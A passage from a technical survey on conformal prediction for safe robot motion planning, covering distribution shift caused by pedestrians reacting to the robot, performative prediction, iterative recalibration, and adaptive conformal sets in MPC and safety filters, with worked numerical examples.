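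*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* assumes that the robot does not influence how obstacles move, on the grounds that this assumption is common in robot planning and prevents distribution shift. It rules out reactions to the robot, but the robot's route still determines which obstacles come within sensor range, and these may be harder to predict than the average obstacle in the calibration data.

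Even when nothing in a scene moves, a robot's views of it depend on the path the planner chooses. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) studied a four-legged robot that walks among chairs and uses a pre-trained network to draw boxes around them. The network may misjudge a chair from an unfamiliar angle. Suppose an engineer collects views along the paths the robot takes with the raw boxes, and uses them to calculate how much to enlarge the boxes. With the enlarged boxes, the planner chooses different paths and the robot sees the chairs from different angles, so the guarantee for the original views no longer applies.

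Dixit and colleagues solve this by calibrating over all viewpoints together. For each room, they find how much the boxes must be enlarged to contain every chair from every viewpoint, then take a conformal quantile of these amounts across rooms. The result holds for any planner, although in practice "every viewpoint" means a fixed sample of viewpoints that any planner could use. In 100 new simulated rooms, the method kept misdetections below every limit they tried, whereas a conformal baseline that averaged over viewpoints exceeded every limit. Not all of that gap is evidence of shift, because the test counted a trial as a failure if the robot mistook any obstacle for free space at any moment, and an average over viewpoints wouldn't limit that probability even if the robot had kept to its old paths.

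This works for chairs because an engineer can view the same room from every position. A pedestrian crosses only once, and she might have walked differently if the robot had stood somewhere else. For people, a more practical fix is to calibrate dense and sparse scenes separately, like the groups at the kerb in the earlier example. The mix of dense and sparse scenes then doesn't matter, as long as the dense crowds the robot enters resemble those in the recordings. They may not if the planner pushes through the middle of a crowd and the recordings show robots that kept to the edge.

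### Reactions: the radius changes the people it describes

Suppose that on the empty square, the 1.1-metre disc contains 90% of pedestrians. When the robot crosses, four in five walk as before, but one in five hesitates or swerves, and the disc contains only half of those who do. Coverage falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) shows why recordings of pedestrians go out of date whenever the car's behaviour changes. In its example, a pedestrian's next position depends on her current state, the car's state and controls, and her own intentions. Even if her way of reacting stays fixed, she will move differently when the car does. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car is therefore not exchangeable with one who faces an accelerating car. The paper, which Lindemann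 co-wrote, states that the earlier approach fails in this setting.

The engineer can record again with the robot in the square, but the new data will describe people around a robot that uses the old radius. Binny and Dixit (2025) describe this problem in *Who Moved My Distribution?* They first collect trajectories, with distribution D, using a controller that adds no safety margin. They then use conformal prediction to calculate a margin from the errors, the radius q = CP(D). When the robot drives with that margin, the other agents respond to its new behaviour, so the trajectories have a new distribution F(q) and the errors change. They call this change endogenous distribution shift.

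For example, suppose people are less disturbed when the robot leaves them more room, so that driving with radius r gives a 90th-percentile error of 2 − 0.5r metres. Starting from the old radius of 1.1 metres, the engineer measures an error of 1.45 metres and adopts that as the new radius. Repeating this gives 1.28, then 1.36, and the radius eventually settles at about 1.33 metres, where it equals the error. Until then, coverage is below 90% in every round where the radius is smaller than the error it produces.

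If people respond more strongly, recalibration may never settle. With an error of 3 − 1.2r, the successive radii are 1.1, 1.68, 0.98 and 1.82, moving further each round from 1.36, the only radius that would reproduce itself. Here a change in the radius alters the error by 1.2 times as much, compared with half as much in the first case. Binny and Dixit prove convergence under a condition that limits this response. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that convergence to a fixed point is a different guarantee from coverage after each update, which is what matters to the people who meet the robot in the meantime.

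Some of the misses that reactions to the robot cause are harmless. A pedestrian who stops to let the robot pass may end up outside the disc predicted to contain her, but stopping also makes a collision less likely.

An engineer could also give the predictor the robot's plan as an input, so that it forecasts a reaction to each candidate path. Lindemann and colleagues observed in 2023 that such interactive planners lacked quantifiable safety guarantees. One difficulty is that the prediction sets now differ between plans, so choosing a plan also selects a set, and the selection problem returns. The recordings also contain reactions only to plans that earlier planners chose, so the forecasts are least reliable for new plans.

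### Performative prediction

Statisticians had studied the same circularity before roboticists applied the idea to conformal regions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank uses predictions of default to decide who gets a loan, and the loan itself affects whether the customer can repay. They observe that when developers ignore this influence, it appears as an unwanted distribution shift, which developers routinely handle by retraining.

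In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, each predictor produces its own data distribution. A predictor is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the distribution it produces, so that retraining on the new data would leave it unchanged. They give conditions under which repeated retraining reaches such a point. The radius of 1.33 metres in the example is stable in the same sense. The example differs in that pedestrians respond to the robot's motion and never see its forecasts, so a change in the planner or the radius can shift the data even if the predictor stays the same.

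A stable system can still be a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. For example, if a robot drives so aggressively that everybody stops when it approaches, a predictor that always forecasts "stops" will be very accurate. Its prediction sets will be tiny and have excellent coverage, even though people would not want to share a pavement with the robot.

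Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, combine the two theories and ask when conformal sets can have their promised coverage at a stable point. They measure shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The sensitivity L is an upper bound on how far the data distribution shifts per unit of change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee both the target coverage and an informative prediction set in every environment with that sensitivity. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires about four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 about a hundred times as much.

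In the lending example, L is large when a loan strongly affects repayment and many applicants have scores near the bank's threshold. The equivalent on the square would be pedestrians who react strongly and are often undecided about whether to give way. The impossibility result is about the worst environment with a given L, so a particular square could still be manageable. L also depends on how one measures the distance between two predictors, and engineers have no standard measure for a pedestrian crossing.

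### Is the shift small for a cautious robot?

Lindemann and colleagues reply, reasonably, that a conservatively driven car leaves pedestrians' behaviour roughly unchanged. If they are right, their assumption is nearly true and the guarantee is only slightly too optimistic. They also mention that robust versions of conformal prediction can allow for distributions close to the original.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when a new case comes from a different distribution than the calibration data, split conformal coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the robot's presence shifts the distribution of whole episodes by 3% in this distance, coverage guaranteed at 95% would still be at least 92%, which many engineers would accept.

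But the shift has to be small compared with the permitted miscoverage. In the earlier 20-step example, the probability of a miss at each step was at most 0.25%. If reactions shift the errors at each step by 1%, that probability could rise to 1.25%, and the bound on the probability of a miss during the episode rises from 5% to 25%.

An average shift can also be small because the robot rarely comes near anyone. Suppose it passes close to a pedestrian in 4% of crossings and people react only then. The total variation distance is at most 4%, so a 95% guarantee still ensures at least 91% coverage overall. But coverage could be zero in the close passes, where collisions are most likely. The reply is therefore a more convincing defence of average coverage than of safety.

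Estimating the total variation distance between distributions of whole trajectories would take an impractical amount of data, but the engineer needs to compare only how often people leave their regions. The engineer can keep the predictor and radius fixed, film the same square with and without the robot at randomly chosen times, and count the crossings with at least one miss. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in episode coverage from 95% to 92%, at the 5% significance level, would require about 1,050 independent crossings in each condition. Close passes need a separate count, and because they are rare, collecting enough of them would take much longer.

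The comparison would also apply only to the planner the engineer tested. If the engineer later makes the regions smaller, for example with a joint score or DISC, the robot will pass closer to people, and a small shift measured with the old margin is weak evidence of how they will react to the new one.

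## Theorems that allow agents to react

Recordings made under one plan can still support a guarantee for the next if changing the plan moves people's paths by no more than a known amount. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, who described the circular dependence between planner and pedestrian, built a method on such a limit. They posted it in November 2025 and presented it at the 2026 Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, where they called the results, to the best of their knowledge, the first valid safety guarantees for interactive settings. Recalibration schemes such as those of Binny and Dixit and of Huang and colleagues aim for a radius that eventually settles. The new method is meant to keep coverage on target in every round, including those before the radius settles.

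### Deploy, recalibrate, enlarge

Each round consists of many crossings in which the car carries out the same plan.

1. Solve the planning problem with the current radius r. The solution is a complete list of controls for the crossing, such as one velocity per step.
2. Carry out that list in many crossings and record the pedestrians.
3. For each crossing, find the largest distance at any step between the pedestrian and her forecast path. A high quantile of these distances is q, the radius that would have been enough for the plan just used.
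4. Add to q the furthest that her path could move under the next plan. The sum is the new radius.

Because step 3 uses the largest error in each crossing, q covers a whole episode. The value of q also includes the earlier correction for an unlucky calibration set, with 95% confidence.

Step 4 needs a sensitivity bound. Suppose the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, could meet the car twice, once under the old plan and once under the new one. The constant β_T limits how far apart her two paths can be at any of the T steps:

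max‖y_t(new) − y_t(old)‖ ≤ β_T × max‖u_t(new) − u_t(old)‖,

where y_t is her position and u_t is the car's control at step t. If β_T is 0.5 and the car's velocity never differs between the plans by more than 0.4 metres per second, her path moves by at most 0.2 metres. Her forecast error can't grow by more than that either, so a radius of q + 0.2 covers her under the new plan at least as well as q did under the old one. Statisticians developed this technique, adversarially robust conformal prediction, to guarantee coverage under any perturbation up to a stated size. Here the perturbation is the change of plan.

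The new radius depends on the new plan, though, and the planner needs the radius to compute the plan. One solution is to search. The engineer tries a radius, solves the planning problem for it, and checks whether the radius is at least q plus β_T times the change in the plan. Each trial requires a full run of the planner. A cheaper solution assumes a second limit, L_U, on how much the plan changes per metre of radius. The product κ = β_T × L_U is then the furthest a pedestrian's path can move, in metres, when the radius changes by one metre. The new radius has to satisfy

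r_next ≥ q + κ|r_next − r|,

and when q ≤ r, the smallest solution is

r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With r = 2, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, the new radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. The radius has shrunk by 0.96 metres, so pedestrians may stray a further 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres, which gives 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. If the next rounds also give q = 0.8, the radius falls to 0.85 and then 0.81. When q is larger than r, the radius has to grow, and the formula becomes (q − κr)/(1 − κ). With r = 1, q = 1.3 and the same κ, the new radius is 1.4 metres.

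The extra term prevents undercoverage in the earlier example, where people are less disturbed by a wider berth and their 90th-percentile error is 2 − 0.5r metres. If an engineer starts with a radius of 2 metres, the measured error is 1 metre. Plain recalibration adopts 1 metre as the new radius, but the error then rises to 1.5 metres and coverage falls below 90%. The new rule, with κ = 0.5, sets the radius to (1 + 1)/1.5 = 1.33 metres, and the error under that radius is also 1.33 metres. The radius matches the error after one step only because these people respond exactly as strongly as κ allows.

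### What the theorem assumes

The proof covers only plans that the car fixes before the crossing and does not adjust during it. All learning takes place between rounds. If a pedestrian trips in front of the car, the car in the theorem drives on. A real car would brake, which would usually be safer, but the proof would no longer apply because the car's controls would depend on the pedestrian's movements. β_T compares only lists of controls settled in advance. So the theorem does not cover MPC, and it can't use MPC's small one-step regions.

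The first round needs a radius that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough to be valid for any plan the car might use. This is easy on a wide square, but on a narrow pavement a radius that large may leave no feasible plan, and then the method can't start. Later rounds also need a feasible plan at each new radius.

The formula for a growing radius requires κ < 1. If κ were 1 or more, each metre added to the radius could add a metre or more to the error, and the radius might never become large enough to cover the error. This requirement excludes the earlier example in which the error was 3 − 1.2r.

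The theorem requires κ < 1/3 for convergence. Let e be the distance between the current radius and the fixed point, the radius that would reproduce itself. Apart from sampling error, the proof bounds the next distance by 2κ/(1 − κ) × e, which is smaller than e only if κ is below a third. At κ = 0.25, the distance shrinks by at least a third each round. Sampling error stops the distance from reaching zero, but if q is always within 2 centimetres of its true value, the radius ends up within 2/(1 − 3κ) = 8 centimetres of the fixed point. The threshold of a third comes from rounds in which the radius grows. When the radius shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ < 1. A radius that starts high and only decreases can therefore settle even when κ is well above a third.

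A finite L_U may be the hardest condition to meet for a robot among people. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that it exists when the planning problem is convex and has a single, well-behaved solution. Keeping a distance from a pedestrian is not a convex constraint, since the car can pass on either side of her. When the radius shrinks from 1.3 to 1.2 metres, a gap may open in front of her, and the best plan may jump from passing behind her to passing in front. No finite L_U bounds such a jump. The search method avoids this problem by comparing the actual plans, but it still needs β_T.

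Finally, the 95% confidence applies to one round at a time. Over 20 rounds, the 5% chance of failure allowed in each round adds up to 100%, so the union bound guarantees nothing about all 20 together. Using a slightly higher percentile of the errors would fix this. With 1,000 crossings per round, the 95.5th percentile instead of the 93.9th would give 95% confidence for all 20.

### A car and a pedestrian, then six drones

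In the first simulation, a car had to reach a goal in 50 steps while staying at least 0.8 metres from one pedestrian. If the units are metres and seconds, the crossing lasted five seconds. The pedestrian walked at half a metre per second and also moved directly away from the car, faster when it was closer. By design, the predictor did not model this reaction. The target was 90%, and each round had 1,000 crossings.

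Under both versions of the new rule, the radius fell from its large starting value and settled near 0.78 metres. Episode coverage and safety stayed at the target while the plan's cost fell. When the team recalibrated each round but left out the extra term, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered as the radius settled. Two rules that never updated q kept a radius of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero.

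The fall is that steep partly because of the simulation. The random part of each pedestrian's walk adds up to a standard deviation of only about 0.11 metres in each direction by the end, so all the simulated pedestrians make nearly the same detour. A radius slightly smaller than that detour misses almost all of them. Real pedestrians vary far more, so a radius that is too small would probably miss only some of them.

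Near-zero coverage also doesn't mean that the car nearly always came too close to the pedestrian. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measured safety separately, but for the uncorrected rules their discussion reports only the loss of coverage, not a rate of safety violations. With a radius of 0.54 metres, the car stayed 1.34 metres from the pedestrian's forecast position, so she could break the 0.8-metre limit only by being more than 0.54 metres off her forecast and roughly in the car's direction. Since she always moved away from the car, many of the forecast misses must have been harmless. Some may not have been, because moving away early in the crossing can leave her where the car goes later. The test is therefore strong evidence that reactions can destroy coverage, but weak evidence about collisions.

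The second simulation had one controlled drone among five others. The team set κ to 0.6, too high for the convergence theorem to apply, and used 200 flights per round to calibrate. The radius still fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and about 1.02 after five, which is expected because it can only shrink. The drone's reward for progress rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Coverage stayed above 90%, and all 100 test flights in each round were safe.

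Safety was also 100% under every uncorrected rule. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had trained together to avoid collisions equally strongly and behaved as if every drone did the same. Changes in the controlled drone's plan therefore barely affected their behaviour, which explains why coverage didn't fall sharply even without the correction. Collisions were also easy to avoid, because the other drones steered to avoid them too and a collision meant coming within 0.115 metres, about a ninth of the final radius. The test therefore can't show whether the correction prevents collisions.

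The drone calibration also has a gap. The team calculated a quantile for each of the five drones and used the largest. This guarantees 90% coverage for each drone separately but, by a union bound, only 50% for all five at once. Lindemann and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by calibrating on the largest error among the agents. The measured coverage was fine, so the gap affects only the theorem's guarantee.

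### Controllers that use feedback

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, extends the rule to controllers that respond to the current state at every moment. It uses control barrier functions. A barrier function h gives every state a number, which is zero or more if the state is safe. When h is close to zero, the controller may let it fall only slowly, so that h never becomes negative. If the robot's model of its own motion may be wrong by up to r, the controller keeps a margin proportional to r.

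The uncertainty in this paper is the error in that model, and there are no agents that react. But the circularity is the same, because the robot's movements determine which model errors it encounters.

In one worked example, a system is safe as long as its position x is at least zero. In the model, a positive control raises x, but in reality it lowers x. The engineer collects data with a constant negative control, which actually raises x, so every run is safe. The engineer then takes a high quantile of the model error as the margin. To respect that margin, the barrier controller applies a positive control and drives x below zero. With the paper's values, both coverage and safety are zero, and a larger margin would only make the controller push harder in the wrong direction. Few engineers would deploy a model with the sign wrong, but the example proves that a system that is always safe under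 the controller used for calibration can always fail under a different one.

In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, the damage was much milder. Against a target of again 90%, coverage was 66.8% when calibrating once, 87.2% when recalibrating without the extra term, and 99.8% with the new rule. All three kept the robot safe in every run. Having a margin can still matter even when its exact coverage does not. In a pendulum test, the controller met its stability condition in every run with any of the calibrated margins, but in only 36% of runs with no margin.

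This theorem assumes that chance enters only through the starting state, so applying it to a crossing by treating the pedestrian as part of the system would require everything she decides during the crossing to be settled at the start. The robot would also need, at every moment, an action that keeps h from falling too fast, although it controls only its own actions. A robot that replans among people needs a theorem that allows both feedback and people who react, but separate theorems cover these two conditions.

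### Can anyone know how sensitive pedestrians are?

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for β_T from limits on how strongly each agent's next state depends on the current states and controls. They warn that β_T can be far too cautious even for moderate T, because it grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their car simulation, if the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the formula gives a β_T of about 190. This means that changing the car's velocity by one metre per second might move the pedestrian by 190 metres in five seconds. Her reaction never exceeds one metre per second, so the real difference can't be more than ten metres.

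In practice, they estimate the sensitivity from data. The engineer runs the system with a range of radii, records the plans and the pedestrians' paths, and takes the steepest change between any two runs as the estimate. Under some conditions on the sampling, this estimate is a valid upper bound with a chosen confidence. It lowers the overall confidence, so 95% for the calibration and 95% for the sensitivity give 90% together.

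This works well in a simulator, where the engineer can replay the same pedestrian with the same random numbers and change only the car. On a real street, nobody can observe the same person, with the same intentions, responding to two different plans. A small change in the car's motion can also change a real person's decision. Suppose that slowing the car by 0.1 metres per second persuades a pedestrian to cross instead of waiting. After four seconds of walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second, she is 5.6 metres from where she would have been, so β_T is at least 56. If a smaller change can alter someone else's decision, β_T is even larger, and there may be no finite value that covers everybody.

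For coverage, however, a weaker assumption is enough. The rule for r_next still works if κ limits only how fast the error quantile of the whole population changes with the radius. That quantile can change smoothly even when individual decisions flip, because different people flip at different radii. The engineer can measure it by driving with several radii at randomly chosen times, without replaying any individual encounter.

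The measurements still have to include close passes, where people react most. In the car simulation, the pedestrian's reaction speed changes about 18 times as much per metre when the car is one metre away as when it is four metres away. An engineer who measured only with cautious radii would get a κ much too small for the tighter plans the method is supposed to reach. It seems feasible to measure κ well enough for one planner at one crossing, over a range of radii the robot has already tried. For individual pedestrians on any street, the sensitivity probably can't be known well enough to support a guarantee.

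### Limits on the shift, and limits by region

Some methods limit how much the distribution changes as a whole, rather than how far each person moves. A shift lowers coverage by at most its total variation distance, so an engineer who wants 95% coverage and expects a shift of at most 2% can calibrate at 97%. If the permitted shift is as large as the permitted miscoverage, the radius becomes infinite and the method fails.

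In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) apply robust conformal prediction to planning in environments where behaviour changes with traffic density, visibility or social norms. The guarantees of such methods hold for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object in their barrier-function paper that this requires exact knowledge of the set of possible distributions. An upper limit on the distance would be enough, although overestimating it makes the radius larger. But when the robot causes the shift, the limit has to hold for whatever plan the planner chooses after the radius has changed, and an engineer is unlikely to know such a limit without testing those plans.

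Two other projects try to reduce the shift that the robust step must account for. Wang et al. (2026) give the predictor the car's planned controls, so that the forecast already includes the expected reaction, and enlarge the error bound to compensate for the remaining shift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, from TU Delft, uses MPC. It applies conformal prediction to detect when another agent departs from the behaviour in the training data, and robust conformal prediction to size the regions during such interactions. This suits a robot that replans, but the detector can respond only after the agent has begun to behave unusually, so the regions drawn just before then are still based on the old data.

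An engineer can also calibrate by region. This means dividing the joint states of robot and pedestrian into cells, such as "robot two metres away and approaching", and calculating a separate error bound for each. If people's behaviour depends only on the joint state and the cells are small, a new plan changes how often each cell occurs but not the errors inside it. *SPARC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies control among agents whose unknown motion depends on the robot's. A later method by Wang, Gao and Yin uses the division into cells.

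Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues criticise the cell method because the data it needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of the four position coordinates into ten gives 10,000 cells, and 90% coverage in every cell needs at least 90,000 recordings in total. Adding the four velocity coordinates raises that to 900 million. They also say the method does not remove the circular dependence, because within a cell of any practical size, a new plan can still lead more often to the states where people are hardest to predict.

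### Starting from a policy that is already safe

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the robot's behaviour changes and needs no model of how people respond to it. The engineer has a cautious policy known to be safe, records of what happened when it acted, and a new policy that performs better but is untested. Both policies choose actions at random with known probabilities. The method caps the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking an action to the cautious policy's. If the cap is 4 and the robot goes first in 5% of comparable scenes under the cautious policy, it can go first in at most 20% of them under the new one.

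The records already contain people's reactions to each action, so weighting the records by the ratio gives an estimate of the new policy's risk. A cap of 4 also means that the new policy can cause at most four times as many violations as the old one. If the engineer estimated the risk at many caps and chose the highest that looked safe, the choice would favour caps whose estimates happened to be too low, which is the selection problem again. Prinster and colleagues use conformal calibration to correct for this and to set the cap from a finite number of records. They control the expected rate of violations directly, so they don't need to infer safety from coverage.

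The method's probability ratios cause two problems for robots. An MPC planner normally picks one action with certainty, and if the old planner never took that action, the ratio of the new probability to the old is infinite and exceeds any finite cap. Ratios also multiply over a sequence of actions. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 steps, it is about 117 times as likely to take the whole path, and a few records of that path would dominate the estimate. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, where they could treat each action as a single unit.

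These theorems also assume a stationary environment, meaning that the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same distribution of responses. A pedestrian can still react to the robot in front of her, but the assumption fails if regular users of the square learn over several weeks that the robot has started going first more often, and stop giving way to it or start keeping out of its path.

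## Guarantees that adapt during operation

If regular users of a square learn how a robot behaves, a radius that the engineer fixed in advance can go out of date. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the radius while the robot works, enlarging the prediction sets after each miss and shrinking them slightly after each hit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proved that the share of misses then approaches the target over time however the data change, even if people get used to the robot, react to it or try to confuse it. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it is much weaker than a guarantee for a whole episode.

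### How the sets grow and shrink

The robot keeps a running miscoverage level α_t, which starts at the target α. At each step it sorts its own past errors and takes the quantile at 1 − α_t as the radius. It then observes where the pedestrian went and updates the level:

α_next = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if she was outside the set and 0 if she was inside, and λ is the step size.

With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level α_t by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so one miss cancels 19 hits. A miss at the first step moves the radius from the 95th percentile of past errors to about the 96th. After six misses in a row from the start, α_t is below zero and the set becomes the whole plane, so the next step must be a hit. If α_t reaches 1, the set is empty and the next step must be a miss.

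With a larger step size, the sets respond faster but become unstable. With λ = 0.1, a single miss at the start lowers α_t to −0.045, and the set covers the whole plane for the next ten steps, leaving an MPC planner with no feasible plan.

### Why exchangeability is unnecessary

Suppose the robot has M misses in T steps. Adding up all the updates gives a final level of

α_end = α + λ(αT − M), so M/T − α = (α − α_end)/(λT).

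The level can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it is below 0, the set covers everything, so the next step is a hit and the level rises. Once it is above 1, the next step is a miss and the level falls. It therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ, and average miscoverage differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ).

This argument relies on the robot's own count of misses and not on a probability distribution, so it holds for any sequence of errors, including errors that the robot causes.

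With α = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.96/10 = 0.096, so it allows miscoverage of up to 14.6%. This is too pessimistic about misses, because the large term, 1 − α, covers the opposite case, in which too few misses make α_t climb towards 1. Too many misses make α_t fall, and it starts only 0.05 above zero. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-sided bound, under which the miss rate exceeds α by at most (α + λ)/(Tλ). Here that is 0.006, so at most 5.6% of the steps can be misses.

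### Fifty misses in one encounter

A 5% average over 1,000 steps allows 50 misses, which can all occur in a row. Suppose the robot first passes people who are standing still, whose positions its predictor forecasts almost perfectly, and has 950 hits in a row. Each hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so α_t climbs from 0.05 to 0.525 and the radius falls to the 47.5th percentile of past errors. Then somebody starts to walk erratically. The first miss raises the radius only to the 48.5th percentile, and the past errors all come from predictions for people standing still. If the errors for the person walking are larger than all the earlier ones, the sets can miss that person 50 times in a row before α_t returns to 0.05, and average miscoverage over the 1,000 steps is still exactly 5%. At ten steps a second, those misses last five seconds, about as long as one close pass.

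This is an extreme case. Ordinary pedestrians vary enough that sets this small would have missed some of them earlier, which would have kept α_t lower. Calculating the radius from only the 30 most recent errors also helps, because her large errors soon fill the window. In this example, the radius would reach the size of her errors after about 12 misses. But even a fast method enlarges the set only after a miss, so when a pedestrian first moves unexpectedly, the robot is still using a radius calculated from earlier, more predictable steps.

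Gibbs and Candès checked how misses spread out in real data by predicting the volatility of share prices, with a 90% coverage target. They examined 12 shares and show four, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. Under the adaptive rule, coverage over any 500 trading days stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. This suggests that long clusters of misses are avoidable in practice, but an average over 500 steps is too coarse to reveal a cluster as short as one encounter.

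### Adaptive sets in model predictive control

Dixit and colleagues (2023) were the first in this line of work to put adaptive sets into an MPC planner. They wanted to drop the assumption, made by Lindemann and colleagues in their earlier proof, that agents ignore the robot. They give the example of a pedestrian who stops because the robot has come too close.

MPC needs a radius for every step it looks ahead, but the robot can't check a ten-step forecast until ten steps later. Dixit and colleagues therefore compare each new observation with all the earlier forecasts for that moment, and keep a separate level and error list for each look-ahead. The radius for ten steps ahead comes from forecasts at least ten steps old, so it can be wrong if people have just changed their behaviour. The theorem covers only the one-step radii, which is enough for MPC.

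*CoSMO* (2026), a paper on robot navigation with semantic maps, bounds how much delayed observations can increase miscoverage at the moment of planning. If observations arrive τ steps late and the error distribution can shift by at most Δ per step, the increase is at most τΔ. A delay of ten steps and a drift of 0.5% per step could therefore add up to five percentage points. To use this result, an engineer has to assume a limit on how fast people's behavior changes, which is the kind of assumption the adaptive method was meant to avoid.

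Dixit and colleagues aimed to keep the robot safe with probability at least 1 − α at each moment. They proved that the average of these probabilities over time is at least 1 − α, minus the finite-time term, provided that the planner finds a feasible plan at every step. A 95% average would allow one safety violation in every 20-step crossing.

Feasibility is harder to ensure here than with a fixed radius, because the method sometimes requires an infinite one. Dixit and colleagues replace the infinite radius with the largest error physically possible, given how fast an agent can accelerate. This preserves coverage if that error bound is correct, but the robot may still be unable to avoid a region that large.

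Dixit and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone that had to avoid a frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each permitted failure rate. At 2.5%, the planner stayed feasible in 83.8% of the runs and avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. At 5%, it stayed feasible in 80.9% and avoided the frisbee in all of them. A planner with Gaussian error estimates stayed feasible in about 97% of runs and had no collisions in those, but it kept further away. Its closest approach averaged 5.27, against 2.91 for the adaptive planner at 2.5%. Adaptation therefore made the drone less cautious, but the theorem didn't apply to the 16% to 19% of runs in which the planner became infeasible. Dixit and colleagues attribute the infeasibility to sudden changes in the size of the sets when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller. A frisbee can't react to a drone, so the test doesn't cover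 the halting pedestrian that motivated the work.

### A robot that is unsure of its own position

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same adaptive regions for a robot that sees the pedestrians clearly but knows its own position only to within a block of four grid cells. Its planner simulates many random futures and picks the action with the best average result. A safety shield removes dangerous actions from this search, working backwards from the last forecast, three steps ahead. The shield keeps an action only if, from every cell the robot might occupy, it leads outside the prediction regions and leaves another safe action for the following step.

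Their theorem says that the robot's probability of being safe, averaged over the long run, is at least 95% if its estimate of where it might be is accurate. The proof assumes the regions have 95% coverage at every moment and every look-ahead, which is more than Dixit and colleagues proved. Average coverage of 95% one step ahead is enough for the theorem's conclusion, as long as the shield always leaves the robot an action.

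A guarantee about the long-run average guarantees nothing about a short walk, though. Sheng and colleagues used a step size of 0.0008, which makes the one-sided bound on the excess miss rate 63.5/T after T steps. That bound allows every one of the first 66 steps to be a miss. In their worked example, which uses the 30 most recent errors, the radius is the largest of the 30. The adaptive rule would choose anything other than the largest error only after 24 misses in a row or 363 hits in a row, so nearly all the adaptation comes from the sliding window.

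The planner steered a robot among recorded pedestrians from three datasets, with up to 200 people in a scene. The robot kept the required distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the scene, so it met the 95% target in all of them. With a shield that avoided only the forecast positions, the range was 93.1% to 96.9%.

In the busiest dataset, the robot was at a safe distance at least 95.1% of the time, but most runs still broke the distance constraint at some point. The closest the robot came to a pedestrian in each run averaged between 0.24 and 0.28 grid cells, about half the required 0.5. Given the spread that Sheng and colleagues report, at least 65% of those runs must have included a violation.

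### Adapting to a wrong model, with a cap on the radius

Some robots have a safety filter, which lets the ordinary controller act until a learned safety value falls too low and then switches to a backup controller. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adapt the threshold for switching. Their method, ACoFi, compares each safety value with an updated value one step later and switches sooner in future if the first was too high. In the long run, at most a share α of the ordinary controller's steps can take the learned value below the required level. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and point out that early violations provide the feedback that makes the filter switch sooner.

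A learned safety value can be consistent from one step to the next and still be wrong about the world. Cao and Bansal (2026) show this with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained the car's world model on ordinary ground, where it learned to predict the robot's next observation in compressed form. They then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the distance between the world model's prediction and what the robot observed. It draws an adaptive set around the next prediction and acts on the worst safety value in that set. This filter reacted to the patch early enough to steer the car away.

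An infinite radius would be useless because the set would include states that can't occur, and at least one of them would nearly always look unsafe. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius using whole recorded trajectories. For each recording, they find the radius that contains all but a chosen share of its steps, and then take a conformal quantile of these radii across the recordings. In their hardware tests, the adaptive rule allowed 20% of the steps to fall outside the set, and the cap allowed another 25%. With 75% confidence, the theorem limits the share of steps outside the set to 45% plus a finite-time term. For a ten-second run at 15 steps a second, that term is 11%, which raises the limit to 56%.

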